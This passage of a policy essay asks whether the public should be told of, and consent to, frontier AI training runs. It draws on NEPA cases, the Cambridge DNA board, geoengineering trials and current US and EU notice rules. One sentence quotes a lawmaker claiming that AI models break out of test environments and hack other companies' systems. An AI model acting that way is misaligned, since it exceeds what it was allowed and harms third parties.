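The breeder programme fell under NEPA because the federal government ran it. Universities and companies do most other research, and a dispute over research into frost on potatoes shows how NEPA can sometimes apply to their work too.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, banned the release of genetically engineered organisms in experiments it supported. Two years later it allowed its director to make exceptions. In 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, asked for an exception so they could spray engineered bacteria on crops at six sites. They had altered a type of bacteria that helps frost form on leaves so that it no longer did so.

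NIH announced the request in the Federal Register and invited comments, but received none. Its own scientific advisers backed the plan by only seven votes to five, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the advisers approved the plan 19 to 0. Expert review, rather than public notice, therefore produced the one clear improvement to the experiment.

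The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued in September 1983 with two other groups. A judge halted the experiment a week before it was due to start, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). NIH had written only one sentence about the danger that the bacteria might spread, copying it almost word for word from the scientists' own application. In it, NIH said that few living cells would travel, but not what those cells might do.

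The university argued that NEPA binds only federal agencies. The court answered that the university needed NIH's approval because it received NIH money for this type of research. Without a proper assessment, that approval was invalid. But the court refused to block all similar experiments or to require a statement covering all of them. In its view, NEPA requires a review at the "point of commitment", and NIH had made no commitment by allowing exceptions in 1978. The court did tell NIH to consider a programme-wide study.

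Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the Foundation had stayed silent while NIH was considering the request. He thought it would be a "national catastrophe" if delays from lawsuits crippled genetic engineering. Under the permitting law of December 2026, the Foundation probably could not have sued, because it had not commented.

A private company with no NIH funding did not need NIH's approval, although many firms followed the rules voluntarily. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) filled this gap by requiring a permit under pesticide law. The Foundation challenged the permit of one such company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, but the court upheld it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The company and the Berkeley scientists both carried out their field tests in 1987. The public's lawsuit had delayed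 the experiment by almost three years and led to a closer look at the risks.

NEPA did not help two men in Hawaii who sued in March 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner feared that the machine would destroy the Earth, and argued that it might create a black hole or another runaway process. CERN, the European organisation that built the collider, had published a safety review that found no basis for concern.

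The US District Court for the District of Hawaii decided *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) on whether American involvement in CERN's collider amounted to a "major federal action", so the judge never had to decide whether the collider was safe. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Courts had already found a 10% share too small in another case. The judge dismissed the suit on 26 September, by which time the collider had started up and broken down after nine days (Legal Planet, *Can NEPA save the world?*, 2009).

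In 2010, an appeals court added two more reasons for dismissing the lawsuit. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the decision, in which the judges found that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear and no "credible threat of harm". They also noted that an order against the US government would not affect CERN, which was not a party to the case.

The public lost little in this case, because the physics was reassuring. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. But the first ruling depended only on money and control, so it would have been the same if the danger had been real. AI developers also have no comparable natural record to cite.

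### Residents and a named site

Local governments can sometimes act on research in their territory even when NEPA does not apply. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so in 1976, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Scientists had themselves called for a pause on some of these experiments in 1974. NIH released its safety guidelines for the research on 23 June 1976, the day of Cambridge's first public hearing.

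The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a ban. After a second crowded hearing in July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest of NIH's four levels (Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*). According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the council later extended the moratorium by three months. The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the matter.

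The city manager chose the board's members himself. Some people wanted him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral residents, but he rejected this in his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) because he expected it to create antagonism. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none of them had done research in biology. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

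They unanimously recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some additional safeguards. The council adopted their proposals in February 1977, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* went beyond NIH's rules by requiring institutions to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a new city committee.

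The board changed the conditions of the research but did not stop it. Without the board, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have needed to follow only the federal guidelines. The board also satisfied people on both sides. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board for "educating itself" and for its sober judgement, according to The Harvard Crimson. Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive scientists away.

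In four months, a few people without scientific training reached a decision that experts respected. This is encouraging for AI, which critics might call too technical for the public. But the board had a manageable question about particular laboratories in one city, and the moratorium gave it time to answer it.

Residents of the Florida Keys voted directly on an experiment. The British company Oxitec had bred male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their offspring, to shrink the population of a species that spreads Zika and other diseases. It wanted to test them in Key Haven, a neighbourhood surrounded mostly by water. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial in August 2016. Because many residents objected, the local mosquito control district then put the trial to two non-binding votes, one in Key Haven and one across Monroe County, as the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified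 Mosquitoes* explains.

On 8 November, 65% of voters in Key Haven, the proposed site, opposed the trial, while 58% in the county supported it (WLRN, 2016). In the Swiss nuclear waste case, by contrast, the host village accepted a project that the rest of the canton refused.

The mosquito control board could have used the county's result to overrule Key Haven. Its chairman, Phil Goodman, thought voters there had received bad information about safety, but he told KFF Health News that he expected the board to go ahead at a different site in the county. The board approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. Oxitec first released mosquitoes in the Keys in 2021, using a newer strain in other neighbourhoods.

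Key Haven's vote therefore probably changed where the trial took place, though the vote was not legally binding. The board could easily respect it because the Keys had other suitable islands.

### Objecting to a harmless first step

Oxitec's opponents mostly worried about the trial itself, while opponents of a Harvard balloon flight in 2021 worried about what might follow it. The flight was part of SCoPEx, a project to study whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Frank Keutsch's research group planned to launch the balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, that June.

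The team only wanted to test the balloon's propellers, power supply and communications. The balloon would carry no particles or equipment for releasing them. The Keutsch Group pointed out that there had been more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019 alone, so this one was fairly ordinary. The team had nevertheless promised not to fly without a recommendation from an independent advisory committee that Harvard had set up to oversee the project.

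The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sami people, and several Swedish environmental organisations wrote to the committee in late February. In their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they objected that nobody had consulted the Sami or Swedish society at large, and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences.

At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation, which would have managed the flight, cancelled it in agreement with Harvard. The Harvard Crimson reports that the corporation had talked to experts, interested parties and the advisory committee. The committee had recommended suspending any flights in Sweden until it could consult the public there, including Indigenous people. Harvard ended the whole project in March 2024.

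The objection very likely stopped the 2021 flight, because the committee's recommendation addressed the lack of consultation the Saami Council had complained about. It is less clear whether the objection caused the project's cancellation three years later. The Sami had no legal right to refuse the flight, but they had influence because Harvard's researchers had agreed in advance to follow outside advice and the space corporation did not want to proceed without public support.

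Supporters of the research reasonably complained that if opponents can stop even a harmless test, scientists may never find out whether the technology is dangerous, and a government might one day use it in an emergency without knowing. But the 1973 breeder ruling suggests why people might object so early. A first test attracts money and expertise to a technology, which makes each later step harder to refuse.

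### ARIA's rules for climate experiments

A British funding agency has tried to meet both concerns. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate, including five outdoor experiments. It allows small tests, but only after an assessment and talks with local people. Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the committee that oversaw SCoPEx, is now on ARIA's oversight committee.

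ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) describes how the agency approves an outdoor experiment. The agency first pays the researchers to consult the community and plan the test, but holds back the money for the test itself. The oversight committee then considers the scientific value, the risks, the quality of the consultation and the wider effects on society. It can reject a plan once and demand changes, but after that it can only advise. ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision.

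ARIA's current rules, set out in *Programme oversight + governance*, also require that any effects disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. The rules give local people some measure of each of the five powers.

| Power | What ARIA's rules provide |
|---|---|
| To be told | Independent environmental and legal assessments, which ARIA publishes before the experiment |
| To be heard | Meetings with the researchers while the plan can still change |
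| To get a reasoned answer | The committee's advice and the chief executive's reply, both public before the experiment starts |
| To bargain | A part in designing the experiment |
| To refuse | ARIA puts the experiment on hold if local support is insufficient |

So far one experiment has gone through the whole process. Researchers wanted to thicken Arctic sea ice in Nunavut, northern Canada, by pumping seawater onto the surface in winter so that it freezes. The oversight committee recommended approval on 9 December 2025, provided that the project respected Indigenous rights and the researchers kept talking to local communities (ARIA's Oversight Committee, 2025).

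Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, agreed nine days later. His letter, ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), states that the communities of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq had given free, prior and informed consent. He required the researchers, before starting, to explain to residents how they would record dissent and how a community could withdraw its consent.

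These conditions are stricter than any that a frontier AI developer has accepted for a training run, but they have weaknesses. Gur relied on evidence of consent that the researchers themselves had supplied. He also asked ARIA's staff to do their best to consult two larger Inuit organisations, one national and one international, before the experiment began in January, only a few weeks later. The team had already chosen the site and method, so those organisations could not have had much influence on either.

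The test started on 0.1 square kilometres of ice and may grow to up to one square kilometre if the communities support it, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. Residents can therefore see the results of a small trial before they agree to a larger one. Mongabay's *In the Canadian Arctic, an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice* (2026) reports that by the end of May the treated ice was 50 centimetres thicker than the ice around it. That figure comes from the project team.

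In Britain, ARIA has not yet confirmed any sites. Drones may electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a football pitch in winter 2027, and a test that sprays seawater to brighten clouds will not begin before 2028. People near those sites should have more time to respond than the Inuit organisations had.

ARIA can impose these rules because it pays for the research, but they do not bind the private companies that have begun to raise money for climate cooling. A government that wanted similar rules for private AI developers would need to control something the developers depend on, such as permits or access to public computing power.

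The rules also leave open who would decide whether to use the technology. Two Arctic communities can consent to a test on nearby ice, but not to a cooler climate on behalf of everyone else. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors. The players could not agree in any of them on how to govern the release of particles into the stratosphere. Some governments in the exercise used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. That line is even harder to draw in AI, because the training run that tests a new method also produces a model the company can sell.

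## How a frontier model is planned and who is told before training starts

ARIA can require a consultation before it funds a climate experiment. Most AI companies fund their own training, so they plan it in private, and the public usually learns of a model on the day it is released. By then the company has made a series of decisions, some of them years earlier.

### The decisions in order

Companies rarely publish their schedules, so the times in this table are approximate, and the stages often overlap.

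| Decision | Timing | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | One to three years before the run | The largest run the company could carry out |
| Data | Months to years before the run, with later additions | What the model can learn, and whose work it learns from |
| Pre-training | Months of planning, then a run of several weeks to a few months | The model's size, its general ability and much of the cost |
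| Post-training | Weeks to months, and often again after release | Behaviour and skills, such as programming |
| Internal use | Often weeks or months before release | What the model may do inside the company |
| Release | After the company's final tests | Who can use the model, and whether anyone can copy it |

The decision about chips and power is the hardest to undo. Data centres take so long to build that a company has to commit to one well before it knows exactly what it will train there. Chips lose value quickly and cost money even when idle, so the company has a strong reason to use them, though they don't oblige it to train any particular model. This pressure is a milder form of what worried the judges in the breeder reactor case.

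Belfield argues that a cluster of chips drawing 1 gigawatt makes economic sense only for a frontier training run. If so, building one would give some advance warning of a run. The warning is weaker if the company can also use the cluster to answer users' questions.

Outsiders can more easily understand some decisions about data. If a developer includes a lot of biological sequence data (the letters of genes and proteins), the model may become better at designing medicines and also at helping to design a dangerous virus. The developer can leave this data out before training, but can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from it.

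Most of the planning for pre-training happens before the run begins. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 145 days to do that much computation, and a cluster four times as powerful would need about 36. Runs can therefore become much larger without taking longer, so the public does not automatically get more time to react when models are larger.

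Post-training was once a fairly small addition to pre-training. It now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. xAI indicated that it used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

Employees usually work with a new model before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Harm can begin during this period, before a rule that applies only at release could prevent it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's complaint that AI companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

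### Why one training run is hard to pick out

A duty to give notice before training depends on training having a clear beginning. Training usually had one when a company pre-trained a model, adjusted it briefly and released it. Companies now release models in quick succession and may train the same one several times. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Outsiders could not tell from the names whether each model came from a new pre-training run or from further work on an old one.

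Lawmakers have responded by counting all the training that goes into a model:

total computation = pre-training + every later round of training

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for each later round. The total passes 10^26 during the second of these rounds, when the model may already have millions of users. Counting the later rounds closes a loophole, but the duty then begins after the company has made most of the important decisions. To give earlier notice, the company would have to forecast its later training at the start.

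Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work, rather than for the final training of the models it released. A company can settle a model's design through such experiments without any of them reaching a legal threshold. It can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's ability with much less computation.

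Managers still know when a large training run is about to start, so the company can give notice beforehand. It is harder to define such a run in a way that outsiders can check and that a company can't evade by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

### Present notice duties

The main rules differ in what they cover, but none of them lets the public comment on a planned run.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | What the public sees | Public comment on a model |
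|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will reach it | European Commission | A list of models above the threshold | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A company signs it and has a model covered by the rule above | Safety framework within four weeks of notification; model report by release | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | No |
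| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Framework updated yearly; model report by release; summaries of risks from internal use every three months | The public, and the state's emergency office for incidents and internal use | Framework and model report, with redactions | No, but anyone may report an incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for large companies | From January 2027: model report by release; incidents within 72 hours | The public, and an office in the state's financial regulator | Framework and model report, with redactions | No |
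| Illinois, SB 315 | Developing frontier models | Standing safety framework; reports after incidents | The public and state authorities | Safety framework | No |
| US reporting scheme, 2023–24 (rescinded) | 10^26 FLOP | While training was planned or under way | Commerce Department | Nothing about individual runs | No |
| White House order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Before release | Federal agencies | No required disclosure | No |
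| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies signed it | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | White House task force | A roadmap for safety controls | No |

The European rule comes closest to requiring notice before training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines call for a company to estimate a model's total computation before it starts a large pre-training run, so the company should often know by then that it will cross the threshold. But it then has two weeks to give notice, which can be longer than the run. If the company makes its estimate on the first day of the run, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP before the deadline.

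The company may also argue to the Commission that its model does not pose the risks the rule is meant for. The public has no matching right to reply, and no say over a particular model. It had some say over the general rules, because about 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code promise to assess risks throughout development.

The United States briefly had a scheme that covered plans further in advance. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report both ongoing and planned training above 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every three months, including plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. Anyone could comment on the proposed rule, but companies would have sent their reports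 to officials in confidence.

State laws now govern much of what developers disclose about frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework explains how a company will assess the risks of its models in general, so residents who read one may still not know that a training run is about to begin.

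California's summaries of risks from internal use cover models before release, but the state keeps them out of its public records. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies its law to influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Publishing more of those summaries could therefore set a precedent.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. The June order set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). In practice, however, companies may have less freedom. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current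 approach.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the September accord. By 31 December each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January each must set minimum internal standards for those controls, and a board committee should have met to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline while starting an unannounced training run.

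### What a company could disclose

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Belfield asks what the companies could disclose under that promise before a training run, and considers the likely objections.

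| Information | Use to the public and governments | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Schools, job centres and safety testers could prepare | Competitors could change their own release plans |
| Total computation | Anyone could see whether the run would cross a legal threshold | It suggests the model's cost and ability |
| Contents of the data | Experts could look for risks, such as biological sequence data | Rivals could learn about valuable datasets, and copyright owners might sue |
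| Expected abilities and risks | Governments could prepare, and later compare the forecast with the result | Competitors could learn what the company expects to achieve |
| Checks during training | People could judge whether the company would notice a dangerous surprise | Details might expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner and power source of the chips | The public would know who is responsible and could estimate emissions | Attackers could choose a target |
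| Security measures | Governments could see where a company needs help | Details would help attackers |

The list also covers who will test the model, what support they will have and how many weeks they will get. This item may be the most useful for holding a company to its word, because anyone could check after the release whether the testers got the promised time.

Outsiders could also check the figures against each other. A 60-day run on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example should total about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company had announced only 5 × 10^25, they could ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Belfield adds the data and the expected abilities to this comparison, since scaling laws relate both to the amount of computation.

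Companies already hold this information, and Belfield reasonably expects that writing it down would cost very little compared with the training run. The security concern is also manageable, because a company could publish a short statement and give the details only to its government.

Commercial secrecy is the harder problem. Belfield would weigh it against the public benefit item by item, but people could easily disagree about the result. For example, the public needs to know a training run's dates to respond in time, but those dates are also among the facts a competitor would most like to have. Announcing only the month or quarter of a run would reveal less, though a rival might still work out the likely release date.

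Publishing the whole list would give people only one of the five powers, the power to be told. Belfield's proposal is about sharing information and does not oblige a company to invite or answer comments.

### Bills that would reach training

Congress has been moving towards stronger rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with laws that states have already passed. Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. On December 2, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

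The table uses the July text of FRONTIER and Hashim and colleagues' account of the other two.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses risk | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main check before release | A public report on the model | A licence | Government safety standards, with power to block the model |
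| Reach before or during training | Company registration, and emergency orders to suspend development | The licence applies to release | Possible limits on growing capabilities or on what goes into development |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could file it once a year and start any number of training runs without mentioning them.

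The government could also suspend development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Commerce Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could probably meet that test for a model that had already behaved dangerously, but much less easily for one that does not exist yet.

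FRONTIER would give the public a small role. People could comment on the general rules, as with most federal regulations, and could report a safety incident in confidence. The responsible official must review every incident report from a developer but only "may review" one from a member of the public. Each model's public report would have to include a way to contact the company, though the bill does not require a reply.

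The public would have no part in the most important judgement, which is whether a model's risk is acceptable. The bill treats the risk as acceptable if safety measures ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. For the largest developers, a licensed private organisation would assess this. The assessment requires technical knowledge, but also a view on how much danger a given benefit is worth, and technical experts have no special authority on that.

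MONITOR would give the government more power over a finished model, because a developer could not release it without approval. A company that expected a refusal might plan a safer model from the start, as some agencies do when they expect a court challenge to their environmental reviews. But approval would come only after the company had paid for the training, which creates the same problem as a late review of the breeder programme.

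SAFE goes further than the other two. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could in principle limit how much larger a company's next run may be than its last, so its authority would cover how large a model to build as well as its release. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

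Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues regard as its biggest problem. Companies could complete several training runs in that time, although the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. SAFE's sponsors have asked experts and safety leaders for advice on the text. Hashim and colleagues don't describe any role for the public in setting the limits. If CAISI set them through ordinary rule-making, people could comment on a general limit, even if not on individual runs.

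Lawmakers have already proposed controlling what goes into training. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress would have created an office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) later proposed a federal testing programme to gather evidence for future rules. States are also considering direct limits. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

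AI companies have circulated weaker proposals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft by Anthropic could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI published a blueprint that would require evaluations before release. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the blueprint's main requirements, including outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. The same objection applies to any law that relies on testing, which is one reason to consider limits on inputs, since they are easier to measure.

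### The companies' own proposals for limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

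OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring a model's progress by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a text of N words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity for models until better safeguards are in place.

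A limit based on how well a model predicts text has a clear advantage for public notice, because a company could use scaling laws to estimate before training whether the model would cross it. A limit that depends on laboratory tests of what the finished model can do gives much less warning.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using it as a measure could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

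Kaplan's objection is strong, because reinforcement learning already accounts for a large share of some models' training. A company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at programming or hacking. Adding a limit on total computation would catch some of this, and tests during post-training could catch more, but each measure would make the rule harder for the public to understand.

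Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation as well as voluntary action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, not only on whether companies build it. A shared limit on capability would connect the question of whether to build with the question of how, because each time the laboratories wanted to raise the limit, someone would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough to continue. Under OpenAI's proposal, the laboratories would agree on the limits among themselves, and such an agreement gives outsiders no right to see the evidence or to object.

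## Who is affected by a training run and whether they can consent

If AI laboratories agreed on limits among themselves, as OpenAI has suggested, the results would still affect everyone else. The affected groups range from a family living next to a gas turbine to the world's population. A consent process that suits one group can be useless for another.

### Four groups

| Group | Effects | When they arise | Can the developer leave one person out? |
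|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the computing site | Noise, air pollution, water use, higher electricity bills | While the machines run | No, though it can build elsewhere |
| People whose work is in the data | The company copies their books, pictures or code, and the model may compete with them | Copying before training, competition after release | Mostly yes, before training |
| Workers and users | Lost or changed jobs, better or worse services, bad advice | After release, or once the company uses the model itself | Users can stay away, but workers often can't |
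| Everyone exposed to severe misuse or loss of control | Cyberattacks, a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, AI that people cannot control | Mostly after training, sometimes during tests | No |

One person can belong to several groups. A translator may find her work in the training data, lose customers to the finished model and still use it every day.

Only a few of these effects come from training itself. Neighbours hear the same fans whether the chips are training a model or answering questions. The clearest harm specific to training is the copying of people's work. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' claims, but the authors never had a chance to refuse the copying. European Union law comes closer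 to consent because it lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining. An opt-out is practical because a company can drop one novel and still train the model.

Most of the other effects depend on a later decision to use or release the model. One could therefore argue that the public needs a say only at that point. A simple breakdown of the risk shows what this would miss:

P(harm) = P(training) × P(use or theft | training) × P(harm | use or theft)

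If the company doesn't train the model, the first factor is zero and so is the risk from that model. Training the model but not releasing it lowers the second factor, but not to zero, because someone could still steal the model and employees could still use it inside the company. The money already spent also creates pressure to release, as the judges in the breeder reactor case warned. People who would be harmed by a release therefore have some claim to a say before training, though a weaker one than if training led automatically to the harm.

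### The all-affected principle

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace this idea to the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code, which held that "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments, but many of its supporters now apply it to companies too.

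The best-known modern defence of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, by the philosopher Robert Goodin (2007). Goodin points out that people cannot settle by vote who should have a vote, because they would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Giving votes to everyone the decision affects seems to solve this, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide. If they stop a training run, a clerk who would have lost her job to the model keeps it and is no worse off. Nobody could therefore draw up the list of voters in advance. Goodin concludes that everyone whom any possible outcome might affect should have a vote. Since most decisions have distant consequences, this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

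Critics treat this conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. They argue that people would face endless votes on subjects they know nothing about, and that those with little at stake could outvote those with a great deal. Dahl called the principle probably the best general one available, but he also recognized how widely it could extend the vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

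The objection is strong for a school timetable or a local road, but weaker for frontier AI, because there are few very large training runs and their possible effects reach most of the world. Goodin also argues, in *Democratically Binding* (2011), that democracy could ideally have no limits on who votes, but would still need limits on what they may vote on.

The principle also leaves open how much say each person should get. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each vote by how strongly the decision affects the voter. Suppose a decision affects 100 neighbours 1,000 times as strongly as it affects each of a million users. The neighbours' votes would then count for 100,000 and the users' for 1,000,000, giving the neighbours about 9% of the total. Weighting would help them, but they would still lose if the users disagreed. For a training run, nobody could calculate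 the weights beforehand, because the effects depend on what the model turns out to be able to do.

Another scheme that Angell and Huseby discuss gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions. Someone who worries about AI could use most of it on training runs. This avoids measuring the effects, but it favors people who follow the subject closely, as comment periods already do.

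Fung and Gray count several forms of influence besides voting, including speaking at a council, belonging to a union that bargains, and a legal duty on decision-makers to consider people's interests. They describe a modest use of the principle as an early warning. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, someone should investigate whether this is unjust. Training decisions easily meet that test, even if the right remedy is ordinary legislation rather than a worldwide vote.

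### Why nobody can collect unanimous consent

In medical research, each volunteer must agree to take part after learning the risks. Some engineers and philosophers have proposed the same rule for new technology, since introducing it amounts to an experiment on society. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, explains why this doesn't work. It may be impossible to identify everyone the technology could harm. Even if they could all be identified, requiring each person's consent would let any one of them block the technology, however large the benefits to everyone else.

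If a training run required the consent of all eight billion people, some would certainly refuse. Even if only one in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, and one would be enough to block the run. A few people might refuse just to demand payment.

Requiring unanimous consent also favours the status quo. A veto protects people who object to training, but not a patient who might have been cured with a better model and never consented to going without it. This bias may be reasonable where the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, but defending it on those grounds requires judging the size of the risk as well as who consents.

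Van de Poel also distinguishes individual risks from collective ones. Suppose a model exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-billion chance of death. If the deaths are independent, as with rare bad medical advice, about eight people will die. If the risk is collective, as with loss of control, probably nobody will die, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone will. A consent form would list the same odds for each person in both cases, but most people would consider these very different decisions for a society to make.

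Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, suggested a looser form of consent. The developer would publish the information that a rational person needs, and a group of people with similar interests and exposure would consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel asks whether that group would have to be unanimous. If so, one member could again veto the decision, and if not, the minority has not consented. The necessary information may also not exist, because some risks of a new technology are unknown until people use it.

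### What could replace individual consent

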